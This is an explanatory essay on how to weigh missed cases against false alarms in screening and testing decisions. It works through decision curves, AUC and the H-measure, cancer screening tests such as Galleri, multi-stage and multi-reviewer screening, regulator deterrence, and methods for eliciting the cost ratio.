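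The curves for A and B cross where 90 − 180ω = 70 − 45ω, which again gives 135ω = 20. They must cross at the same ω as the total costs, because net benefit per 1,000 people is the number of ill people minus the total cost, and the number of ill people is the same for both tests.

Comparing only A with B leaves out the options of following up everyone or nobody without a test. The hospital should follow up everyone if the threshold is below 1.4% and nobody if it is above 61%. Between those limits, A is best up to 12.9% and B is best above that.

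The curves also show how much the choice of test matters when the plausible range for ω includes the switch point. Suppose the doctors can only agree that ω lies between 1/20 and 1/4. At one end A is better by about 13 units per 1,000 people, and at the other B is better by about 14, where a unit is the harm from one missed case. With differences this large, the hospital has good reason to ask doctors and patients about their thresholds. If the range were only 1/8 to 1/6, the wrong choice would lose less than four units.

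When a model gives each patient a probability, the threshold both sets ω and serves as the cutoff, so the numbers of true and false positives change along the curve. A badly calibrated model therefore loses net benefit even when its ROC curve is unaffected. At a threshold of 1/3, the overconfident osteoarthritis model has a net benefit of 0.208 per patient, compared with 0.242 for an accurate one.

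Net benefit leaves out the expense and unpleasantness of the test itself. To include them, the hospital has to express them as a fraction of the harm of missing a case and subtract that fraction. At a threshold of 10%, this would cancel test A's whole benefit if testing about 14 people were as bad as missing one case.

### The area under the curve

Researchers often want one number for each test, and the most common choice is the area under the ROC curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen good candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. The area is 0.5 for a worthless test and 1 for a perfect one. In the 1,000-candidate example, it is 0.92 for the original test and 0.998 for the better one. For a test that gives only a yes or a no, the area is (1 + s − f)/2, so it is 0.85 for A and 0.825 for B.

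The area can be calculated without stating a cost ratio, which is a large part of its appeal. Hand (2009), in *Measuring Classifier Performance*, argued that it nevertheless depends on cost ratios, and on different ones for different tests. Hand considered a screener who doesn't yet know ω but will use the best cutoff once it is known. This screener could judge a test by averaging its loss over the possible values of ω. Hand proved that the area amounts to such an average, and worked out how much weight it gives to each value.

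The weights come from the test's own results. Pick a candidate at random and treat the posterior probability that the test gives this candidate as the break-even probability. Scale the two costs so that they add up to 1, and calculate the expected loss at the best cutoff for those costs. The average of this loss over all candidates is

2b(1 − b)(1 − area)

So a larger area always means a smaller average loss. But two tests give the same people different posterior probabilities, so the average covers different cost ratios for each test. The table shows how much weight the area gives to three ranges in the 1,000-candidate example.

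| Break-even probability | Weight for the original test | Weight for the better test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 77% | 88% |
| 10% to 90% | 21% | 4% |
| Above 90% | 1% | 8% |

The better test gives most candidates a probability close to 0 or 1, so judging it by the area puts almost no weight on the middle range. Judging the original test by the area puts about a fifth of the weight there. Hand objects that the harm of a miss depends on the disease and its treatment, not on which test the hospital is evaluating.

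Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the loss with the same weights for every test. The original version weights each break-even probability c by 6c(1 − c), which is highest at 50%. The measure then rescales the average loss so that a worthless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On this scale A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.35, which reverses the order given by the area.

The reversal happens because only 4.6% of the weight falls on break-even probabilities below 12.9%, where A is the better test. A doctor who considers a missed cancer twenty times as bad as a false alarm is well inside that range, so the H-measure's ranking is the wrong one for that doctor to use. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2014), in *A Better Beta for the H Measure of Classification Performance*, later moved the peak of the weights to the base rate because missing a member of a rare group is usually the more serious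 error. In this example, that raises the weight on the range where A is better to about 20%, but B still ranks higher.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) defended the area in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They pointed out that Hand's result assumes the screener always uses the best cutoff. If the cutoff is instead the score of a randomly chosen candidate, and the break-even probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 whatever the cutoff, then the expected loss falls linearly as the area rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every test.

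This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it describes a screener who ignores costs when choosing a cutoff. Few people would want to judge a cancer test by how well it serves such a screener. For those who want to assume the best cutoff, Flach and colleagues recommend averaging the loss with equal weight on every break-even probability, which they consider simpler than Hand's weights.

The area can also be defended as a measure of ranking, without reference to loss, because it shows how often a test ranks an ill person above a healthy one. Hand's argument is a problem for people who use the area to choose the test that will lead to better decisions. Any single average, including the H-measure, can mislead them, because A and B are each better over part of the range. A screener who can put even rough limits on ω will learn more from the decision curve.

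### Comparisons that the weight does not change

Sometimes one test is at least as good as another on both kinds of error, so the cost ratio can't change which is better. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammogram reading with or without AI support. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. On the ROC graph, AI-supported reading is above the standard method and no further to the right. Counting only misses and false alarms, it has the lower total cost for every ω.

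The conclusion would probably hold even if the false-alarm figures were slightly wrong. At the Dutch rate of 7.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, an improvement of 6.7 percentage points means about one more cancer found per 2,000 examinations. If AI support caused one extra false alarm per 1,000 women, a difference a trial of this size could miss, it would still be the better method unless a false alarm were more than half as bad as a missed cancer.

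The main doubt, which the two counts do not address, is that some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them. Finding those cancers could do more harm than good. If the extra detections matter, fewer women should develop cancer symptoms between screens. Cancers that caused symptoms between screens were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

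*Strength Is Not Value* (Wan and Han, October 2026), a study of data cleaning, provides a more extreme example. Its "tests" are rules for finding errors in databases. One rule might be that all rows with the same provider number should have the same hospital name. A program following this rule groups the rows by provider number and flags any row whose hospital name disagrees with the majority of its group. Analysts often rank such rules by strength, meaning how closely the data fit them. Wan and Han wanted to know whether the strongest rules are also the best at finding errors.

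They planted known errors in three real datasets, covering census records, hospitals and insurance claims. In each of 1,155 experiments, they compared the total cost of the top-ranked rule with the lowest total cost of any available rule. They started with equal costs for misses and false alarms, then varied ω from 1/10 to 10. On the hospital and claims data, the top-ranked rule never had the lowest cost at any of the seven ratios, whichever of three measures of strength they used. On the census data, the top-ranked rule never had the lowest cost under two of the measures, but under the third it did in 52% of runs at every ratio.

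In the claims data, the top-ranked rule grouped rows by claim number, which is unique to each row. Each group had only one member, so no row could disagree with its group. The data therefore fit the rule perfectly, and the rule could not detect any errors. Another rule found almost all the errors with very few false alarms. With equal costs on the hospital data, the lowest-cost rule never cost more than 25 units, while the top-ranked rule cost about 6,100 units more on average. Making false alarms ten times as costly can raise 25 units to at most 250, which is far too little to close the gap.

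Cost ratios can still matter in data cleaning. Wan and Han also describe a hospital rule that found every planted error but raised about 99 false alarms for each one. Using that rule is better than doing nothing only if ω is below 1/99. The size of the loss also changed with the ratio, even where the ranking result did not. The way the program flagged rows could matter a great deal too. In a small comparison on the hospital data, the correlation between one measure of strength and the share of errors found fell from 0.79 to 0.34 when the program flagged every row in a group that disagreed, instead of just the minority.

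### Galleri and the value of finding a cancer

The verdict on Galleri, the blood test that divided the FDA's advisers, depends both on ω and on what happens to people after the test finds a cancer. The FDA's meeting notice, *Molecular and Clinical Genetics Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), describes the test as intended for "the early detection of multiple types of cancer" in adults aged 50 or older. Doctors are supposed to follow up a positive result with further tests.

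ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026) gives results from two large studies of Galleri. In the American study, the test signalled cancer in 287 people. Doctors eventually diagnosed cancer in 173 of them, and the other 114 signals were false alarms. In the first year of the British study, according to data the FDA released, more than 66% of the signals were correct, but the test found only about 30% of the cancers doctors later diagnosed. The *PATHFINDER 2 Fact Sheet* (2025) from GRAIL, which makes Galleri, gives earlier results from the American study, in which the test found 40.4% of cancers and gave false alarms in 0.4% of people without cancer.

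Galleri should be compared with not using it, so its low detection rate of 30% or 40% does not count against it. The cancers it misses would also go undetected at that point without the test. If each cancer found is worth one unit, the net benefit in the American study is 173 − 114ω, which is positive whenever ω is below 1.5. Hardly anyone thinks a false alarm is worse than a missed cancer, so on these counts almost everyone should favour the test.

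But finding a cancer earlier is worth a whole unit only if it prevents the harm that a miss would have caused. Some cancers would have been found in time anyway, some become incurable before any test can find them, and some would never have caused symptoms. Let v be the share of detected cancers for which earlier detection prevents that harm. The net benefit becomes 173v − 114ω, so the test is worth using only if ω is below about 1.5v.

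| Share of detected cancers where finding them earlier helps, v | People helped, out of 173 | Test is worth using if ω is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 173 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 43 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 17 | 0.15 |
| 2% | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0% | 0 | never |

Someone who thinks a false alarm is a twentieth as bad as a preventable miss would need about six of the 173 people to benefit. Someone who thinks it is a fifth as bad would need 23. These figures assume that finding a cancer does no harm to the people who don't benefit. If each finding without benefit is as bad as a false alarm, someone who uses the one-twentieth weight would need about 14 people to benefit instead of six.

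Nobody knows v, and the best evidence so far is disappointing. The British study enrolled 140,000 people and did not achieve its main goal, a statistically significant reduction in late-stage cancers. It was not designed to show fewer cancer deaths, which would have taken many more years. The result doesn't prove that v is zero, since a real but modest reduction could have fallen short of significance. GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026) emphasises that the test found roughly four to seven times more cancers than standard care alone, most of them at earlier stages. That is good evidence about the 173 but little evidence about v, because a cancer found earlier counts as an early detection even if the patient dies on the same date as they would have without the test.

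GRAIL's announcement also gives the committee's votes. All ten voting members agreed that the test is safe. On whether it is effective, six voted yes and four voted no. On whether the benefits are greater than the risks, seven voted yes, two voted no and one abstained. So at least one member voted that the benefits outweigh the risks without voting that the test is effective. Those two votes are consistent if the member thought false alarms do little enough harm that a fair chance of benefit justifies them.

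The committee also wanted GRAIL to drop the claim of "early" detection, and the FDA said it would not consider clinical benefit in its decision, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA advisory committee votes in favor of Galleri approval* (2026). An approval on that basis would settle how well the test detects cancer and leave doctors, patients and insurers to decide v. In The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026), Anthony Letai, the director of the US National Cancer Institute, calls such tests a "great ideal" but warns that using imperfect ones across a large population can cause harm.

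A plain count of cancers may also undervalue Galleri. GRAIL's fact sheet reports that the test found 73.7% of cases among the cancers responsible for two-thirds of cancer deaths, compared with 40.4% of all cancers. ABC News notes that it did better on liver and ovarian cancers than on more common ones such as prostate cancer. The test would therefore look better under a loss function that gives more weight to more serious misses than under one that weighs every cancer equally, provided that finding the deadlier cancers earlier changes their course.

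Galleri could also cause new misses, because people who get an all-clear might skip a mammogram or a colonoscopy that would have found a cancer. The evidence is also less direct than it appears, because the FDA regards the current version of Galleri as a different product from the one used in the two studies. To connect the two versions, GRAIL ran the new one on frozen blood samples from the studies' participants.

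Even the harm of a false alarm is hard to estimate for a test that covers so many diseases. According to FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2023), advisers at an earlier meeting on such tests noted that the harm differs by cancer, and disagreed about whether studies should have to measure cancer deaths. A false alarm that a single scan can rule out does much less harm than one that leads to months of inconclusive tests or an operation.

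## Several stages, several screeners and applicants who respond

A positive Galleri result or a mammogram recall leads to more tests, not straight to treatment. Employers read applications before they interview anyone, and drug companies run small trials before large ones. The cost ratio for an early step depends on what happens at the later ones.

### Adding a second test

If a bad candidate passes an early step, the screener usually only has to pay for the next test and accept a small risk that the candidate passes that too. A good candidate who fails an early step is seldom considered again.

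Suppose the screener with 1,000 candidates, 100 of them good, can buy a second test whose errors are unrelated to the first score. It passes 90% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones, and costs 0.05 units, a twentieth of a miss. For the final decision, ω is 1. Sending a bad candidate to the second test costs 0.05 for the test and another 0.05 for the chance of a false positive. Sending a good candidate there avoids a miss 90% of the time, which is worth 0.85 after paying for the test. The cost ratio for the first step is therefore

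ω₁ = (t + f₂ω)/(s₂ − t) = 0.10/0.85 ≈ 0.12

where t is the price of the second test, and s₂ and f₂ are the shares of good and bad candidates that pass it. The break-even probability falls from 50% to about 11%, and the cutoff from 2.10 to 1.03. Candidates who score above 2.99 have at least an 86% chance of being good, and the screener should select them without paying for the second test.

| | Candidates tested again | Bad candidates selected | Good candidates missed | Cost of second tests | Total cost |
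|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test, cutoff 2.10 | 0 | 16 | 54 | 0 | 70 |
| Two tests, first cutoff still 2.10 | 45 | 2 | 57 | 2 | 61 |
| Two tests, first cutoff 1.03 | 203 | 8 | 23 | 10 | 41 |

A screener who adds the second test but keeps the old cutoff saves 9 units instead of 29, because most of the good candidates the second test could have identified never reach it.

Lenient early screening is worthwhile only if the next test is cheap. If that test costs 0.40 units, the screener should send it only candidates with a 47% to 52% chance of being good, and above 0.425 units the test is not worth using on any candidate. Misses also add up over a long process. If each of five steps independently passes 90% of good candidates, only 59% get through all five.

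### The option to wait

Collecting more data before a decision works like a second test. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, consider a planner who has one estimate of a policy's net benefit, with standard error s₁. The planner can adopt the policy, reject it, or pay c for another study with standard error s₂ and then decide. Regret here includes whatever the planner spends on the extra study. The rule with the smallest worst-case expected regret is:

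- adopt the policy if the estimate is at least τ standard errors above zero
- reject it if the estimate is at least τ standard errors below zero
- otherwise run the second study, and adopt the policy if the average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, is zero or more

The cutoff τ depends only on s₂/s₁ and c/s₁. It grows without limit as the second study becomes cheaper. When the study is too expensive to consider, τ is zero, which gives the empirical success rule. If the planner can pay for several further rounds, the cutoff falls as the rounds run out.

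This gives strict significance tests a defence that does not need a weight of 102 to 1. The usual two-sided 5% cutoff, 1.96, is right if an equally precise second study costs 0.15% of s₁, or a perfect one costs 7% of s₁. But the defence works only if the planner follows an insignificant result with another study instead of treating it as a rejection.

Epanomeritakis and Viviano also allow for asymmetric regret, with Tetenov's weight K on the harm from bad policies. The planner still defers in the middle range, but the two ends of that range are no longer equally far from zero, and the final decision has its own cutoff. To illustrate, raising ω from 1 to 9 in the two-test example moves the range in which the second test is worth buying from 11–86% to 37–98%. The more cautious screener rejects more candidates outright and selects fewer without a second test.

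A planner may not know what another study would cost, so Epanomeritakis and Viviano suggest reporting the cost at which the rule switches from waiting to deciding. They calculated this figure for 42 cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a second study as precise as the first. The median was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000. If a follow-up study cost $500,000, it would be worthwhile for only three of the programmes.

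The ordering differs from a ranking by p-value because larger losses are possible when an estimate is less precise. A study in Bangladesh had a p-value of 0.28 and a switching cost of $198,000. One in Kenya had weaker evidence by the usual standard, with a p-value of 0.38, but its standard error was a tenth as large and its switching cost was $30,000.

The figures for the noisiest studies are hard to believe. A study in Nepal has the highest switching cost, $6.8 million, but an empirical Bayes calculation puts it near the bottom of the list, because another equally noisy estimate would hardly ever change a decision that also draws on the other 41 programmes. The worst-case theory requires that true effects of at least 0.76 standard errors be possible. In the Nepal study, an effect of 0.76 standard errors would be an extra $28 of consumption a month for each $100 transferred, or $340 over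 the twelve months in the calculation.

The cost of waiting also leaves out the benefits that people lose while the second study runs. That may not matter for a policy that will last for decades, but it matters a great deal to patients with a fatal disease.

### What to do when two screeners disagree

A funder who asks two reviewers to judge each proposal needs a rule for when they disagree. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two arrangements they saw as simplified versions of a bureaucracy and a market. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both screeners approve it. In a polyarchy, either screener can approve it alone, as when one company takes up an idea that another has turned down.

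Suppose each of two screeners approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, 64% of good projects (0.8²) and 9% of bad ones (0.3²) pass. If either approval is enough, 96% of good projects (1 − 0.2²) and 51% of bad ones (1 − 0.7²) pass.

The two arrangements differ only in how they treat split decisions, as Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, point out. Split decisions occur for 32% of good projects and 42% of bad ones. With a base rate of b, letting either screener approve is better when

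0.32b > 0.42(1 − b)ω

which simplifies to ω < 0.76 × b/(1 − b). The right-hand side is the odds that a project with one approval and one rejection is good, so this is the break-even rule applied to split decisions. The table adds the options of selecting everyone and selecting nobody.

| Base rate | Select everyone if ω is | Accept either approval if ω is | Require both if ω is | Select nobody if ω is |
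|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | below 0.009 | 0.009 to 0.085 | 0.085 to 0.79 | above 0.79 |
| 50% | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 7.1 | above 7.1 |
| 90% | below 0.73 | 0.73 to 6.9 | 6.9 to 64 | above 64 |

A funder who considers the two mistakes equally bad should therefore fund any proposal with at least one approval when 90% of proposals are good, require both approvals when 50% are good, and fund nothing when only 10% are good.

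A lone screener passes 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, both halfway between the rates for the two arrangements. Its expected cost of errors is also halfway between theirs, so its only possible advantage over the better pair is saving reviewers' time. With 1,000 projects and a base rate of 10%, the second screener in a pair reviews the 350 projects the first approved if both must agree, or the 650 the first rejected if either approval is enough.

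Adding screeners can reduce both kinds of error. If two out of three must approve a project, about 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones pass, and both rates are better than the lone screener's. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of fallible screeners, suitably arranged, could sort projects almost perfectly, and that only the expense prevents this.

### Screeners who adjust, and screeners who think alike

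So far each screener has kept the same standard under both arrangements, but Sah and Stiglitz expect screeners to adjust. A screener whose approvals get a second check can be lenient, while one whose approval is final, and who also sees other people's rejects, should be strict. In one of their examples, which has equal stakes and evenly spread errors, this adjustment reverses the effect of the base rate, so that accepting any project either screener approves becomes the better arrangement when fewer than half of projects are good.

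The reversal does not always occur. Suppose two screeners each see a separate score for every candidate in the 1,000-candidate example, with ω = 1. If both must approve, the best cutoff for each is 1.16 and the total cost is 50 units. If one approval is enough, the best cutoff is 2.33 and the total cost is 57. Requiring both approvals is still better, although only a tenth of the candidates are good. If the screeners could average their scores instead of sharing only a yes or a no, the total cost would fall to 39.

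With these adjusted cutoffs, both arrangements select nearly the same number of candidates, between 77 and 79. Real organisations seem to adjust their cutoffs less. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, tested the theory on more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. Funds suit this test because the stocks they pass over still have prices, so a researcher can count the good ones they missed. Csaszar used descriptions from the research firm Morningstar to work out how many managers had to agree on a purchase, then compared the later returns of the stocks each fund bought with those it did not buy. Funds that required more agreement bought fewer stocks, made fewer bad purchases and missed more good ones, as the theory with fixed standards predicts.

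These funds did not get their structures at random, so cautious managers may have preferred to work by consensus. The result also doesn't show that either structure is more profitable, because that depends on how much each kind of mistake costs.

Csaszar notes that the theory assumes independent errors and leaves out herding, in which people follow each other's judgements. Suppose the second screener in the 80% and 30% example copies the first one's decision half the time. Requiring both approvals then passes 72% of good projects and 19.5% of bad ones, instead of 64% and 9%. With a base rate of 50%, the rule is better than selecting no projects only if ω is below 3.7, compared with 7.1 for independent screeners.

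The choice between the two arrangements still depends on whether ω is above 0.76, because copying halves the rate of split decisions for good and bad projects alike. If the screeners copied each other only on bad projects, a project with a split decision would be more likely to be good, and the threshold would rise to about 1.5. A funder therefore needs to know which kind of project its reviewers tend to misjudge together, as well as how often they agree.

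### Applicants who respond to the standard

All these calculations take the pool of candidates as given, but a laxer standard may attract worse ones. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, models a company that knows whether its product works and a regulator that doesn't. The company must pay c for a trial before it sees the result, and approval is worth b to the company even if the product is useless. It therefore runs a trial of a useless product only if the chance of wrongful approval, multiplied by b, is more than c. The regulator can keep all such products away by committing to a test with a significance level

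α < c/b

If a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million, the level must be below 10%. Companies with good products still apply, because their products are more likely to pass.

Suppose the 1,000 candidates belong to companies facing these costs. With a level just above 10%, all 900 bad candidates apply and the regulator approves about 90 of them. With a level just below 10%, no bad candidates apply, and the regulator approves 76 of the 100 good ones. The only errors are the 24 good candidates it misses, so the total cost of errors is 24 units whatever ω is. A laxer standard would do better only if ω were below about 1/16, so the cutoff depends almost entirely on applicants' incentives rather than on the cost ratio.

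The jump is less abrupt when products range gradually from bad to good. Tetenov proves that a regulator with beliefs about the mix of potential products should always be somewhat more lenient than c/b. When the regulator first loosens the level from c/b, the first bad products to enter are almost harmless, while every good product gains a better chance of approval. The more the regulator expects bad products to outnumber good ones, the closer its best level is to c/b.

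In slides from 2017, Tetenov estimates the level for US drugs. An average final-stage (Phase III) trial costs $119.2 million. Tetenov approximates the profit from approval with the average research spending per approved drug, $802 million, because an earlier study found that profits and research spending were about equal. This gives a level of 14.9%. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times the average, which lowers their level to 2.7%. The table compares these levels with the weights on false positives that would justify them if applicants did not respond.

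| Drug | Level that deters useless drugs | Weight needed if every mistake costs the same | Weight needed if costs grow with the size of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 14.9% | 5.7 | 17 |
| Top tenth by sales | 2.7% | 36 | about 250 |

A regulator could therefore use a test about as strict as the FDA's 2.5% standard for a best-selling drug without thinking that a false positive is hundreds of times as bad as a miss. For an average drug, deterrence alone would not justify a test that strict.

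Significance levels based on error costs vary with the harm to patients, whereas Tetenov's vary with the company's profit, and the two can conflict. Montazerhodjat and Lo used error costs to calculate a level of about 28% for pancreatic cancer. If such a drug would be highly profitable, that level could attract useless candidates, and the assumption behind it, that half of all candidates work, would no longer hold. A regulator can't check this from its records, because they don't include the companies that its current standard deters.

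### How well the assumptions fit

Companies often don't know whether their drugs work. Tetenov shows that the rule can still work under this uncertainty if the evidence is normally distributed and the company's profit does not rise faster and faster with the product's quality. The profit condition may fail because the best drugs can be enormously profitable. In one of Tetenov's examples, approval is worth nothing to the company if its product is harmful, 1 if it has no effect and 10 if it is good. A trial costs 0.5, so the level is 50%. A company that believes its product is 90% likely to be harmful and 10% likely to be good still expects to gain 0.34 from applying, while the regulator expects a loss.

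The 14.9% figure is also based on the assumption that a useless drug would earn as much as an average approved one. If doctors stopped prescribing the useless drug after a few years, the company would gain less from wrongful approval and the regulator could use a more lenient test.

Tetenov's regulator must also commit to rejecting drugs that fail their trials. If the test deters every bad product, even a drug that fails is good, and the regulator would want to approve it. But if companies expected that, those with useless drugs would start applying. If companies knew the quality of their products and could choose how much to spend, the regulator could instead require them to spend as much as approval of a useless drug would be worth to them, and then ignore the data. Few people would trust a regulator that did this, which suggests that trials do more than make bad applications expensive.

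Deterrence also depends on each attempt costing something. A company that must pay for a new trial each time gains nothing by retrying a useless drug, but a researcher who can rerun an analysis for free can keep trying until something passes. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, extend the argument to studies that test several claims. They find that tests should be stricter to the extent that research costs stay fixed as the number of claims grows. If one $15 million trial tests three claims, each worth $100 million on approval, the significance level for each must be below 5% to deter a company with nothing to offer. If each claim needs its own $15 million trial, any level below 15% is enough.

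## Setting the penalty parameter

When each attempt is expensive, deterrence can largely determine how strict a standard should be. In most other cases, the screener still needs a value for ω or whichever penalty parameter the loss function uses. They can put a value on each outcome, ask people what they would accept, look at past decisions, or work out the weight that a given limit implies.

### Putting a value on each outcome

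The most direct method is to list the consequences of each combination of decision and truth, value them in money or health, and apply the formula for ω. This works best when the consequences already have prices. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) applies the method to factories deciding whether to approve a production process. Engineers judge a process by its capability index, which is the distance from the process average to the nearest specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. A common requirement is an index of at least 1.33, but engineers often have to estimate it from only 20 to 50 parts.

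Suppose approving a bad process costs €900,000 in recalls and repairs, while rejecting a good one costs €100,000 in delays. Then ω is 9, and the factory should approve a process only if the chance that it is bad is at most 10%. Under Jiang and Yang's approximation, the estimated index must exceed 1.33 by at least 1.28 standard errors. If the standard error is 0.15, the estimate must be at least 1.52. (The approximation ignores the base rate, so a factory whose processes are mostly sound could accept a lower estimate.)

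Health outcomes are harder to price. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 72 patients and 50 healthcare professionals how much they would pay for a CT colonography (a scan for bowel cancer) that detected an extra 10% of cancers with no more false positives. The median answer was between £201 and £500. With a base rate of 0.2%, the better scan would find one more cancer per 5,000 people, so the median answer implies a value of roughly £1 million to £2.5 million per extra cancer found. If a needless colonoscopy is as bad as losing £1,000, ω is between about 1/1,000 and 1/2,500.

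About a quarter of the participants declined to name a price. The rest were pricing a 1 in 5,000 chance of having a cancer found, and few people can reliably value a chance that small. Money valuations also tend to favour people who can pay more, although in this study the patients offered more than the professionals despite having lower incomes.

### Asking people what they would trade

Another method asks how many false alarms people would accept to avoid one miss, without putting a monetary value on either. Boone and colleagues offered participants a choice between a standard scan, which finds 85% of cancers and clears 95% of people without cancer, and an enhanced scan, which finds 95% of cancers but clears fewer people without cancer. They varied the number of false positives between questions and recorded the highest number at which each participant still preferred the enhanced scan.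 The number of extra false positives accepted for each extra cancer found is 1/ω.

| | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| False positives accepted per extra cancer found (median) | 4,250 | 1,250 |
| Middle half of answers | 2,750 to over 4,250 | 750 to 2,250 |
| Preferred the enhanced scan even at the highest number of false positives | 27 of 72 | 3 of 50 |
| False positives accepted per extra polyp found (median) | 22 | 6 |

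Polyps are growths that can turn into cancer. (The polyp figures seem to count false positives as though nobody screened had a polyp. If a quarter of people have one, as the study assumed, the same answers come to 16.5 and 4.5.)

The patients' median for cancer, 4,250, was the highest number on offer, so the true figure may be higher. Even at 4,250, the break-even probability is about 0.024%, while the chance of cancer after a clear standard scan is about 0.032%. On those numbers, everyone should have a colonoscopy whatever the scan finds, which makes the scan pointless. Participants had heard that one colonoscopy in 500 perforates the bowel, so 4,250 needless ones would cause eight or nine perforations.

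Some patients may hold that view after careful thought. Others probably reacted to the word "cancer" and paid little attention to the numbers. When participants accepted even the highest number of false positives, the researchers gave them more information about the possible harms, and 16 of the 47 who had refused to trade on cancer then changed their minds.

Researchers can also estimate the weight from a series of choices. In *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (Hall, Spencer and colleagues, 2025), 250 women each chose 12 times between two imaginary tests and no screening. The tests differed in how many deaths, false positives, false negatives and needless cancer diagnoses they led to. Each extra death per 10,000 women lowered a test's appeal by 0.14 units and each extra false positive by 0.00068, so one death counted as much as about 205 false positives.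 The survey told the women that about 3% of false positives would lead to unnecessary surgery, so they were accepting about six unnecessary operations to prevent one death.

The women gave a false negative as much weight as about 79 false positives, but 1/79 would be a misleading value for ω because they were comparing tests with the number of deaths held fixed. The weight therefore covers only the other harms of a miss, such as false reassurance. Apart from the four outcomes, the women also preferred being screened to not being screened, by an amount equivalent to about 16 deaths per 10,000.

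Answers vary widely between studies. Hall and colleagues compare their figure with two earlier breast screening studies. Women in one accepted about 48 false positives per death avoided, while many in the other accepted 500 or more, and some accepted 10,000. Some of the variation comes from how researchers ask the question. The *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes a survey in which over 60% of women would accept a 20% false-positive rate for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. That is about seven false positives per cancer detected, which may be below the maximum these women would accept.

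The wording can differ even within a study. In *Preferences for multi-cancer tests (MCTs) in primary care*, family doctors read that the risk of cancer after a positive result was 20%, while members of the public read that a positive result "gets it wrong 8 out of 10 times". These statements are equivalent, but the second sounds worse. Both also describe the average positive result, whereas ω depends on the weakest result people would still want to follow up.

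### Inferring the weight from past decisions

We can infer an unstated weight from past decisions. Suppose a funder marks proposals out of ten and funds everything that scores at least seven. Of the funded projects, 60% succeed, but only 30% of those that scored exactly seven do. The odds of success for these lowest-scoring projects are 0.3/0.7, so the funder has acted as though ω were at most 0.43. Using the overall success rate would give 1.5, which is the same mistake as inferring a cost ratio from the average false discovery rate.

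To find a lower limit for ω, the funder needs to know how the rejected projects would have done. If it funded a random sample of proposals that scored six and 15% of them succeeded, ω would be at least 0.18.

This method assumes that the funder knew these success rates and could have funded more projects. It also copies any bias in the funder's incentives. If an official who fears blame acts on a higher ω than the public would choose, we can infer only the official's ω from the records.

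Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, argue that central bankers deciding whether to act against a possible bubble probably put less weight on missed booms than on false alarms. After a missed boom, a central bank can still soften the crash with low interest rates and emergency lending. If it acts on a false alarm, the public will blame it for cutting good times short. Even when it acts correctly, it may be criticized, because nobody can see the crash it prevented. Alessi and Detken add that the financial crisis of the time might have raised the weight on missed booms. These weights reflect what central bankers have reason to fear, which may differ from the harm a crash does to everyone else.

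### Starting from a limit

Often someone has already limited the number of places or false positives. Each limit implies a weight, called its Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the best possible result would improve if the limit were one unit looser.

In the 1,000-candidate example, suppose the screener wants to miss as few good candidates as possible while selecting no more than v bad ones on average. Let M be the expected number of misses and V the expected number of bad candidates selected. Lagrange's method is to minimise

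M + ω(V − v)

and choose the ω for which V comes out equal to v. Because ωv is a constant, this is the same as minimising M + ωV, which is the total cost of errors. The multiplier on a limit on false positives is therefore exactly the cost ratio. With a limit of about 16 false positives, the best cutoff is 2.10 and ω is 1. Allowing one more false positive would let the screener find about one more good candidate.

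If the limit is on places instead, the screener minimises

M + κ(S − k)

where S is the number selected, k is the number of places and κ is the multiplier. Selecting a candidate who is good with probability p lowers the expected misses by p and uses one place, so it is worthwhile when p is greater than κ. This makes κ the break-even probability, and ω equals κ/(1 − κ). With 62 places, the last candidate selected has a 50% chance of being good, so κ is ½ and ω is again 1. A 63rd place would find half a good candidate on average.

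| Places | Chance that the last one selected is good | Implied ω | Bad candidates selected | Good candidates missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83% | 5.0 | 1.7 | 82 |
| 62 | 50% | 1.0 | 16 | 54 |
| 100 | 32% | 0.46 | 39 | 39 |
| 200 | 12% | 0.14 | 119 | 19 |

The implied weight is a useful check on a budget. For the foundation that pays $100,000 per grant in the hope of a $1 million discovery, ω is 1/9 if nobody else would make the discovery, but a budget of 62 grants implies an ω of 1. A 63rd grant would cost $100,000 and produce an expected $500,000, so the foundation should look for more money and doesn't need to change its view of the two errors.

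A limit on places, like an FDR limit, implies an ω that changes with the candidates, so it is a poor way to choose the weight. If 200 of the 1,000 candidates were good instead of 100, the same 62 places would imply an ω of 5.6, even though the error costs had not changed.

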